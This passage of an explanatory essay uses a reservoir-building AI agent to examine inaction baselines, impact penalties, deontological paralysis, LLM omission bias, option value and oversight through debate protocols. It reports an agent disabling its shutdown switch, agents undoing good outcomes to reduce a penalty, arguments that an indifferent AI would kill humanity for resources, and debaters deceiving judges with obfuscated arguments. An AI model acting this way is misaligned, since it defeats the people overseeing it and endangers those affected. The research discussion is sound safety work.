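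Building and not building lead to equal expected deaths at a risk of about 0.67 percent. Building leads to fewer expected deaths below that figure and more above it, so an agent that knows only the range of risk can't say which option is safer. At 13 million dollars a death, counting the drought deaths adds 26 million dollars to the case for building. With that included, building is better than not building by 56.5 million dollars at the lower risk and worse by 2 million at the higher one.

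The last steps of the argument are that the agent doesn't act and therefore does no harm. But in this valley, people may die because the agent did nothing. A defender could answer that the agent would only have allowed those deaths, a moral claim philosophers have debated at length. In practice, it is also often unclear what counts as doing nothing for a machine.

### What a machine does when it does nothing

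Imagine a computer that controls the reservoir's floodgates, and suppose its program gets stuck during a storm. At least three things could count as doing nothing:

- The computer keeps sending its last command, so a gate that was nearly shut stays nearly shut.
- The computer switches off, and the gate swings open under its own weight.
- The gate carries on with the release schedule that somebody set last week.

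If the water is rising fast, keeping the gate nearly shut could let the reservoir spill over the dam and destroy it, while opening the gate would flood some fields but might save the dam. Following last week's schedule could lead to either result, since its author didn't know about the storm.

One proposal for advanced AI systems is to give the null action a special status. The system would do nothing whenever all its other options look unacceptable, without first having to show that doing nothing is best. This is attractive because a machine that does nothing won't start an irreversible global catastrophe. The proposal suits a machine that gives advice better than one that drives a train or runs an electricity grid, where stopping a blackout may require a split-second decision. Supporters can reply that nobody should put such a machine in charge of a train, but then its safety depends partly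 on what people let it control.

Designers can't assume that a trained system will stay still when it has nothing to do. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These controllers may carry out a task even when nobody has given them one. One remedy is a gate that compares the movements the controller plans for the actual instruction with those it plans for a blank one. If the two are nearly the same, the arm stays where it is with its gripper open. The gate makes this check only at the start of a task. Doing so later could be unsafe, because a robot that opened its gripper while carrying a kettle would drop it.

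*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives language model agents that use software tools a "quit" action, which ends the task at once. Quitting is harmless if the agent hasn't begun, but an agent that quits after withdrawing money from one bank account and before depositing it in another leaves somebody without their money.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) asks an agent to investigate until it has established why it shouldn't act, and only then to stop. The paper calls this "investigated non-action". An agent that refuses to build the reservoir before anyone has looked at the rock hasn't met this standard, but one that refuses after finding a fault in the drill cores has. The standard covers only evidence relevant to the task, so the investigation doesn't have to be endless, but an agent that simply ran out of time wouldn't meet it.

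The agent could also hand the decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected results of an agent that always delegates to a human as its reference point. Delegating may be a better fallback than a frozen gate, provided a well-informed human is available.

### Measuring change against inaction

Researchers who design impact measures have had to define inaction exactly. An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI system's reward if it changes the world more than its task requires. The designers have to choose a baseline, the state of the world from which they measure the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

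r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how heavily the departure counts. Their null action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They compare three baselines:

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may block changes that other people or nature would make |
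| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty can miss delayed effects |

The baselines were tested in simple computer-generated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline and either of two distance measures, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because that would be an irreversible change.

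In another world, a vase will break if it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from that baseline and adds to the agent's penalty at every step. Under several of the measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. If the task were to save 100 people from a drought, those people would be dead in the baseline, and an agent built this way would have a reason to let them die after it had earned its reward.

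Stepwise inaction removes that incentive, because the agent is penalized for each change only once. But an action may cause damage later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both the current world and the baseline world forward, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare what happens.

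The delay matters a lot when the agent could prevent its own shutdown. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives an example in which the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The penalty for an action depends on how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. Suppose the only other goal is to stay on, and each step counts for 99.6 percent as much as the one before, as in the paper's experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, since the agent can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty is therefore only 1 point, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being switched off. The version of the agent that looked only one step ahead failed a test of whether it would leave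 the switch alone.

Turner and colleagues also found that an agent can avoid damage without a list of everything it might damage. In a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out again, a penalty based on just five randomly generated goals was enough to prevent this. Wedging the crate makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any handful of goals will include some that it affects. These worlds had only a few squares, so the result is weak evidence about dams. When the designers gave the penalty a weight above 1, the agent never reached its goal. It stayed put because of the weight they had chosen, not because it had an endless list of factors to consider.

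Even a well-behaved baseline can lead to harm. A driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving there would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but nobody has defined such a baseline in a way that works for every task. Likewise, if the reservoir is full and the dam would fail unless somebody worked the gates, an operator who floods one village does better than one who does nothing.

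### Two cars that stopped

A driverless car has to do something even when its software can't determine what to do next, and engineers choose that fallback in advance. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. According to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits that month, the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

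Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is dangerous. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change the software so that the cars would stay where they were in such a situation.

Staying put caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm what to do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came slowly, and the waiting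 cars added to the congestion.

Requesting help is a good fallback when a single self-driving car can't handle a situation. It works badly when one event affects hundreds of cars at once, because they all need the same few people and block the same streets. Operators of dams on a single river could face the same problem. A storm that one gate controller can't handle will probably be too much for the others as well, and the dams' engineers may be hard to reach because they are calling one another.

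To choose the right fallback, the Cruise car had to detect that someone was underneath it, and the Waymo cars had to detect that the lights were out everywhere. An agent that does nothing because it can't evaluate its situation may lack the information it needs to determine which kind of inaction is safe.

### Killing and letting die

The moral case for leaving the valley alone rests on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only road that will get you there in time is a narrow track with someone on it who can't get out of the way. Most people think you may not run that person over, even though the five will drown.

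The doctrine isn't quite enough to explain this, because if you drive on, you actively save five people rather than just avoid letting them die. MacAskill and Mogensen follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in adding a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount.

Together these principles could settle the choice about the reservoir. Suppose a death the agent causes counts as much as two it allows. Building then does between 3 and 12 units of harm, against 2 for leaving the valley alone, so if we leave the money aside, not building is better at every risk in the range. Any weight above 4/3 on deaths the agent causes gives the same result. An agent with these values has a moral reason to do nothing, which it can work out in a few lines.

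The answer is less clear if the reservoir already exists. Someone may be doing harm by keeping it full if the dam breaks, or by draining it if the drought comes. Bewley's inertia would leave the reservoir as it is, but that choice isn't obviously blameless under the doctrine.

### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the same two principles lead to an absurd result when we count distant effects. Like helping Greaves's old lady across the road, driving to the supermarket can change who is born, and some of those new people will drive too. They cite figures that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in 1,000 accidents are fatal. On those figures, a hundred new drivers will have about one fatal accident among them. The trip also prevents the accidents that the people who would otherwise have existed would have had.

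These harms and benefits cancel in expectation for a theory that adds up consequences, but not if harm counts for more than benefit. In one of the paper's thought experiments, you can shake a box containing a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves someone's life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar either way. MacAskill and Mogensen think it is clear that people who accept the two principles should refuse to shake the box, and that driving to the supermarket is very similar.

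Some invented numbers show how the principles produce this result. Suppose that driving for milk and staying at home would each be followed, over the centuries, by 100 unforeseen deaths and 100 unforeseen rescues. A death you cause counts −2, a death you allow counts −1, and a rescue counts +1 whether you cause it or allow it. Driving scores −200 + 100 = −100. Staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0, if it only allows things to happen. The milk isn't worth 100 points, so on these principles you should stay at home, and the same reasoning rules out nearly everything else you might do.

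If a rescue you carry out counted for more than one you allow, the extra credit for rescues could balance the extra blame for deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that premise with another example. You could use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person have it, so saving people yourself can't matter that much more than allowing somebody else to save them.

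They don't want anyone to sit at home. They think the conclusion is absurd and use it to put pressure on the principles. They answer six objections on the way:

- **Nobody can foresee these effects, so they don't count.** This is Lenman's view. But suppose a button has a chance of killing someone that is just low enough to ignore, and you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You would have to think again, so no single threshold separates the chances that matter from the chances that don't.
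- **Other people's choices come in between.** An arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator is still involved in the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders.
- **The chain of causes is too long and tangled.** If you press a button on a mysterious machine with millions of parts, and you know that it will end by killing someone in the front row, you have killed that person however the machine works.
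- **Nobody is worse off in expectation.** Your trip is as likely to help any given person as to harm them. But a town could say the same of an ambulance programmed to run over one pedestrian whenever that would save more patients, and most people would still object to the ambulance.
- **People who owe their existence to your trip can't complain of it.** That may be true, but those people also crash into others who would have existed anyway. The authors expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the trip.
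- **Sitting still can be a way of doing harm.** If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you don't move, you suffocate them.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the earthquake is an unusual case. They describe another, in which a man lies still in a sealed room, so that dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a bomb that kills someone. He seems only to have allowed the death. But they admit they don't know what makes the earthquake different, and they are "not totally confident" that their argument favours immobility. If it doesn't, they think it probably favours something nearly as bad, such as living without any plans or intentions.

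*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses a narrower principle suggested by David O'Brien. It is based on the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that you intend, or use as a means, as worse than harm that you merely foresee. A shopper who goes out to buy milk doesn't intend to cause a car crash in the next century, so the principle allows the trip. The post points out that relying on this principle means giving up many prohibitions on causing harm. Double effect alone wouldn't forbid the driver on the beach track from driving on, because the driver doesn't intend to kill anyone and the person's death doesn't help to save the five. It also wouldn't forbid the reservoir, because the dam's builders don't intend the flood.

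A forum post, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, says that the doctrine of doing and allowing relies on a narrower idea of causing than the argument needs. In its example, the author's parents caused the author's birth by marrying, but the mother's schoolteacher didn't, even though a different child might have been born without the teacher. This matches how people ordinarily talk, but someone still has to say where the narrower kind of causing stops, and the mystery machine suggests that pointing to a long chain of causes isn't an adequate answer. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, instead examines the idea of harm. She defends the view that harm can consist in making someone worse off than they were before, and concludes that the doctrine can guide decisions about the long term.

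MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. An action aimed at improving the whole long-term future, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic, has possible benefits on the same scale as its unforeseen harms, so the harms needn't outweigh them. But then, as they put it, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", because this solution permits only actions with that aim.

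If the Paralysis Argument were sound, it would support not performing an act you can't evaluate, but following it wouldn't make anybody safer. In the example with invented numbers, 100 people die whether you drive or stay at home, and the only difference is how much of the blame is yours. The argument also rules out driving to buy milk as much as building a dam, so it gives no special reason to be slow to trade lives for resources.

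### The preference for leaving things alone

People would often rather let a larger harm happen than cause a smaller one. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu outbreak that would kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Ritov and Baron asked how many deaths from the vaccine people would tolerate before refusing it for their own child.

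A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any figure below 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, averaging about 5. They would leave a child with twice the risk of dying to avoid causing the death themselves. Someone who applied the same ratio to the reservoir would accept at most one expected death from the dam to prevent two from drought, so the dam's risk of failure would have to be below about 0.33 percent.

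Psychologists call this omission bias, though a believer in the doctrine of doing and allowing would say that it isn't always a mistake. The doctrine is easiest to defend if acting would sacrifice one person for others, as on the beach track. A vaccine puts the same child at risk either way, and the child has no obvious reason to prefer the larger risk. (Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the way Ritov and Baron put their questions had exaggerated the effect.)

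Language models can have a stronger omission bias than people. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared how several leading models of the time and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the rest, which set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than the people did.

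A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while the people didn't. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to open a floodgate and also when asked whether to leave it shut, so its two answers recommend opposite things. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

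The researchers also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. So a model can favor inaction even if it has never faced an endless calculation. But because this bias depends on how a question is worded, whoever writes the question can reverse the model's advice, which makes the bias poor protection for the people below a dam.

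### Waiting until the agent knows more

A better reason for holding back is that the agent may learn something. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that an agent that expects to know more later should be slower to take a step it can't undo than a simple comparison of expected values would suggest. Waiting keeps both options open, a benefit economists call option value.

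Leave the drought aside for a moment, and suppose that the agent thinks failure risks of 0.5 and 2 percent equally likely and will learn next year which is right. The table ignores a year's lost income and the small chance that the dam fails within the year:

| Choice | Balance if the risk is 0.5% | Balance if the risk is 2% | Average (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to undo it | +30.5 | −28 | +1.25 |
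| Build now, and drain the reservoir for 5 million if the risk is high | +30.5 | −5 | +12.75 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +30.5 | 0 | +15.25 |

Waiting is worth 14 million dollars if the dam is permanent, the same as the perfect study of the site, but only 2.5 million if the agent can drain the reservoir cheaply. Most of the value of waiting therefore comes from the dam being permanent.

Waiting has almost no advantage once the drought is included, because building is only $2 million worse than not building even at the higher risk. The average outcome is $27.25 million if the agent builds at once and at most $28.25 million if it waits. Each year without a reservoir also brings 0.04 expected deaths from drought, valued at about $500,000. Those deaths count as a loss from waiting only if the agent ends up building, which happens half the time, so the average loss from each year's delay is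 about $250,000. After about four years, the total loss exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

If the drought can come only next summer and the reservoir could be full by then, waiting is a clear mistake. It can lead to deaths in the drought, which are as permanent as any dam. An agent that waits a year gets an average of 15.25 million, 12 million less than one that builds at once.

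Option value also depends on who will decide later. *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum post about the end of humanity, says that we should delay extinction by default because it is irreversible and survival keeps our options open. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies to people who use this reasoning to set aside doubts about whether the future will be good. If the future goes very badly, the people or machines in control of it will probably lack the power or the wish to fix it, so the option will be worthless in the futures where it is needed. Similarly, if a careful agent leaves the valley alone, a careless company might buy the site and make the later decision.

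Waiting is valuable because the agent will know more when it chooses, so waiting doesn't help an agent that can never reach an answer and keeps calculating without ever choosing.

### When the resources are what people live on

Moral difficulty can slow down only agents that care about morality. The agent has so far cared about the people in the valley, but a powerful AI system might give them no weight at all. For the reservoir, it could then stop at the gain of 50 million dollars, without setting a price per death, counting the people downstream or deciding whether a child's death is worse than an old man's. It would still have to predict floods that could wreck its turbines and people who might try to stop it, but most of the entries on the endless list would be worth zero.

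Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such a system would kill us. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and able to use whatever it finds. The sun holds far more energy than living things do, but the AI could use both, so harvesting the living world would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it used. If the AI enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze anyway. People might also build a second AI that could compete with the first, and Soares thinks killing us would probably be easier than guarding against that forever.

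He doesn't think the AI would keep us for our usefulness. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare us, but he thinks making an AI care about us even slightly is almost as hard as getting all its goals right.

Paul Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's growth by something more like a month than a year, which also makes little difference in the long run. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, would therefore decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or on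 honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. Rival AI systems might try to win a war against each other by seizing what people need, weaker systems might kill to gain control, and some might want to turn the Earth into a data centre. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a little like humans, but expected it to replace us with a version it preferred. He also said he hadn't thought much about the details.

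An AI could use rough figures to decide whether to spare humanity, without listing every consideration. Suppose that killing everyone would increase its resources by a billionth, and that it values our survival as much as a millionth increase. Sparing us is then worth about 1,000 times as much as killing us, and any considerations it overlooked would have to be very large to reverse that. If it gives our survival no value, even a gain of a trillionth would favor killing us. Researchers have inferred exchange rates between lives from the choices of today's language models, but nobody knows how much weight a much more powerful system would give to human survival.

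In between, a system might value our survival at roughly what it would gain by killing us, and be unable to tell which is larger. The argument for safety relies on this case, and the outcome depends on what the system is already doing. Christiano thought the by-products of very fast industrial growth were a more plausible danger to people than a shell around the sun. If the factories are already running when the system stops to think, they will keep heating the planet.

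## Judging a decision that no one can check in full

If the agent announces that it will build the reservoir, a regulator or the people below the dam may have to judge that decision. Like the agent, they can't finish the full calculation, but how much this limits them depends on what they want to know.

Working out in advance which option is best is the hardest task. It can be much easier to check a particular claim about an option the agent has already chosen, such as that the dam will cause fewer than four expected deaths. Reviewers can also ask whether the agent chose reasonably given what it knew, and they can often answer without learning whether a better option existed.

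### Right answers that nobody can compute

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971. Agrawal and Danks use it in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* to ask how people with limited minds should make moral choices.

By one criterion, an act is right if no alternative has better consequences. If the consequences of building the dam and of leaving the valley alone have definite values, building is either right or wrong, even though nobody can work out which.

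In 1981 the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an archangel with no limits on its thinking, which could apply the criterion directly to every case. He also imagined a "prole" who can't think critically and has to rely on intuitive principles. He thought people fall between the two and should use both kinds of thinking. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that someone who cares only about consequences may have good reason not to calculate them each time, because constant calculation can make things worse. An engineer could therefore accept the archangel's standard and still follow a rule such as "never build above a village that has only one road out".

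Such rules have a well-known problem. If the engineer follows the rule when she can see that breaking it would save more lives, she seems to worship the rule. If she adds an exception for every such case, the rule becomes as complicated as the calculation it replaced. Agrawal and Danks answer with an analogy to chess. Players try to control the centre of the board, but they give it up if they see a way to force checkmate in three moves. This works because a player can verify that the three moves lead to checkmate. An engineer may find it much harder to recognize a genuine exception to a rule about dams.

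### Finding a plan and checking one

Suppose the 300 people below the dam live in six hamlets, and the agent has 20 million dollars to move hamlets uphill before it fills the reservoir. It can't move part of a hamlet.

| Hamlet | Cost of moving it (million dollars) | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 80 |
| B | 9 | 63 |
| C | 7 | 52 |
| D | 6 | 45 |
| E | 5 | 33 |
| F | 4 | 27 |

The agent claims that it can move at least 140 people. Its proof is to name hamlets A and B, which cost 20 million dollars and have 143 residents. Anyone can check that in seconds, however long the agent took to find the plan. (Finding it takes some care. An agent that goes down the list in order of residents per dollar, taking each hamlet it can still afford, ends up with D, C and F and moves only 124 people.)

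The claim that no plan moves more than 143 people is harder to check, because it covers all 64 combinations of hamlets. If the agent could move part of a hamlet, its best plan would move D, C and seven elevenths of A, which is just under 148 people. Plans that move only whole hamlets therefore can't move more than 147 people, but a checker would still have to rule out plans that move between 144 and 147.

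With 60 hamlets, checking that a plan meets a target would still take only a page of addition, but there would be more than a billion billion combinations to try. Better methods skip most of them, and a computer can find the best plan quickly when the costs are small whole numbers, as they are here. But nobody knows how to give, for every problem of this kind, a short proof that a plan is the best one.

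Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, apply the same distinction to supervising AI systems. People who couldn't make a robot do a backflip can still judge whether it has done one. Other behaviour is too complicated for people to judge without help.

A regulator rarely needs to know that a plan is the best possible. To approve the dam, it may be enough to know that building it is better than leaving the valley alone. But even this weaker claim may have no short proof, because it depends on the chance that the dam fails. Calculating that chance may require summing over a billion combinations of events, and showing the regulator a few in which the dam holds proves almost nothing about the total.

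### Questioning someone who knows more

A checker who can't do a calculation can sometimes confirm its result by asking questions. Suppose a geologist claims that two rock samples are different, but they look identical to an inspector. The inspector takes them out of sight, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the geologist whether they were swapped. A geologist who can tell them apart will always be right, but one who is bluffing has less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row.

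Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who should accept true claims and very probably reject false ones. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that this kind of questioning can confirm the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including finding the exact chance that a modelled dam fails.

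The theorem applies only to problems with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that it fails if some steps of the calculation require a person's judgment. The verifier can examine the steps of an algorithm but not how the person reached the judgment. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 human judgments all being correct, a verifier who skips one may miss a mistake.

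Spot checks are enough if a few wrong judgments can't change the conclusion. For example, if a false conclusion would require more than 10 percent of the judgments to be wrong, a verifier who checks 44 of them at random has a better than 99 percent chance of catching an error when the conclusion is false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents interactive proofs for such cases, which also make the prover show that it did the rest of the calculation correctly.

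### Debates between two AI systems

Irving and colleagues proposed giving the verifier a second source of help. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. In one example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument instead of comparing everything about the two places.

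The proposal relies on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments, but they also show how it could work in theory. Their example of counting prime numbers adapts easily to the dam.

Suppose the dam's safety depends on 30 independent yes-or-no events, with both outcomes of each equally likely. Alice claims that the dam fails in exactly 10 million of the 1.07 billion combinations. She must then split her total by the first event, heavy rain, into failures with it and failures without it. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that part by the next event, and so on. After 30 rounds only one combination remains, and the judge checks whether the dam fails in it. If Alice's first total was correct, Bob cannot win.

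Judges may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice and the few values needed to check that step. For a calculation with a trillion elementary steps, that comes to 43 bits, or 43 yes-or-no answers. (They give a figure of around 20 for a question with a million bits of data, but that is close to the minimum, and long calculations may need more.)

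These results assume that Bob can always find the mistake. In the debate about the dam, he would have to know the correct number of failures in each part, which may take as much work as the original calculation.

### When Bob can't find the flaw

A dishonest Alice can exploit Bob's limits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying about at least one range, but he can't tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had appeared in debates between people.

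The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets an honest debater win with a reasonable amount of computing, and it needs only a fixed number of human judgments however long the argument is. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps that people could check given enough time. For a dam with a billion combinations of events, that argument could be far too long to write.

In the 2025 protocol, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, and Alice has to identify a probability that is too high or too low. If exactly one of 100 claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob gives each claim a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice can't show that any of these figures is badly wrong, so her obfuscation gains her very little. (A version of the paper from July 2026 corrects an error in its main theorem.)

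The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so it may fail for a decision about one particular dam and the people who live below it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that works for each question separately. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other one does.

Their example is a claim that is true if most of the research papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, but most don't, she must have misrepresented at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob can pick a paper at random from the ones she counted and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misrepresented paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore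 lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right.

This saves a lot of checking when each paper's reliability depends on further claims. Five levels of argument, with 99 claims under each claim, lead to about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of following the lie at each level, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times, with one human judgment at the end of each, would give a 95 percent chance of exposing the lie. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on people's judgments and can't examine their reasoning.

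The rule against sensitive arguments could be a serious obstacle for the reservoir. A dam may be safe only if many conditions all hold, such as a sound foundation, working gates and a clear spillway. If there are 40 conditions and Alice lies about one, checking one at random has only a 1 in 40 chance of catching her. A judge who insists on at least a 1 in 4 chance will reject her argument even when the dam is safe. Backup systems would help because the dam could then survive some failures, so the argument for its safety would not depend on every condition holding.

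### Values and facts that a debate can't supply

In all these theorems, the judge's answers to the small questions at the end count as correct by definition. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a gate opened during a test. But two judges may disagree about whether an eighty-year-old's death counts as much as a child's, and the same protocol could then approve the dam for one judge and reject it for the other. Debate can help people work out what follows from their values, but it can't fill gaps in those values or show that the values are right.

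Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question has no clear answer, for example because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. A debate about the reservoir could also end with no clear answer. They admit that this needs a careful balance, because debate would be useless if that argument always won. They also worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a method that works for telling cats from dogs may fail for difficult moral questions.

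Missing facts are a problem too. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. If no one has drilled into the rock under the dam, neither Alice nor Bob can show the judge what is there. They can argue about how likely a fault is, but neither can raise a danger they haven't thought of.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), outlines how a company might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe enough to do research. The argument excludes questions that involve value judgments, and it requires a setting in which a few mistakes can't do much damage. The reservoir decision meets neither condition, because it involves a value judgment and a single mistake could kill 300 people. Buhl and colleagues also describe the experimental evidence as mixed. Debate made judges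 more accurate in some experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

### Judging how the agent chose

A reviewer who can't confirm the agent's answer can still examine how the agent reached it. Sensitivity analysis is a good place to start. The reviewer changes one factor at a time and finds the value at which the choice reverses. For the original reservoir, with a balance of +11 million dollars:

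| Factor | Value the agent used | Value at which the choice reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Price per expected death | 13 million dollars | 16.7 million dollars |
| Chance that the dam fails | 1 percent | 1.28 percent |
| Deaths if it fails | 300 | 385 |
| Gain before counting deaths | 50 million dollars | 39 million dollars |

Someone who thinks the price should be 17 million dollars now knows that the disagreement is about values, and that another survey of the rock would settle it only by changing the estimate of risk. Readers can also take false comfort from the table, because several factors may be wrong at once. Changing either the price to 14.2 million or the failure chance to 1.2 percent leaves the balance positive, but changing both brings it to about −1.1 million.

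The reviewer can also compare the agent's past estimates with what happened. If the agent gave 200 earlier dams a 1 percent chance of failure, about two should have failed. A record of two failures is decent evidence that the true average risk wasn't 3 percent, because at that risk there would have been only about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer failures. But the reviewer would need a record of roughly 5,000 dams to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from the break-even figure of 1.28 percent with much confidence.

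An agent can have a perfect record of this kind without knowing which dams are more dangerous. If it gives every dam a 1 percent risk, it will look accurate when half of them have a risk of 0.5 percent and the other half 1.5 percent, but it will still be wrong about which dams to build. The reviewer should therefore check whether the dams that the agent called more dangerous did in fact fail more often.

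The agent should also say what it left out and how large it thinks the omissions could be. If it states that disease from the standing water will cost at most 5 million, a doctor who knows about the mosquitoes can refute that with one example, which the doctor couldn't do if the agent only warned that "some effects were not considered".

The people who bear the risk should be among the reviewers. They may know that the only road floods every spring, and they can say whether they accept the risk. At 13 million dollars per expected death, a 1 percent risk of dying comes to 130,000 dollars for each of the 300 people. The agent could offer each of them that amount and still have 11 million dollars left. If each person wants more than about 167,000 dollars, the gain from the dam can't cover the payments. An offer like this is an imperfect test, because children can't accept for themselves, poor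 people may feel forced to accept, and one resident could hold out for an enormous sum. But it is better evidence of what these people will accept than wages paid to workers elsewhere.

The timing of a review also matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, for focusing on justifying finished systems. Older safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For the reservoir, reviewers would need to see the analysis while the agent can still add a second road cheaply, and again whenever an inspection finds something new.

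### When a careful decision kills people

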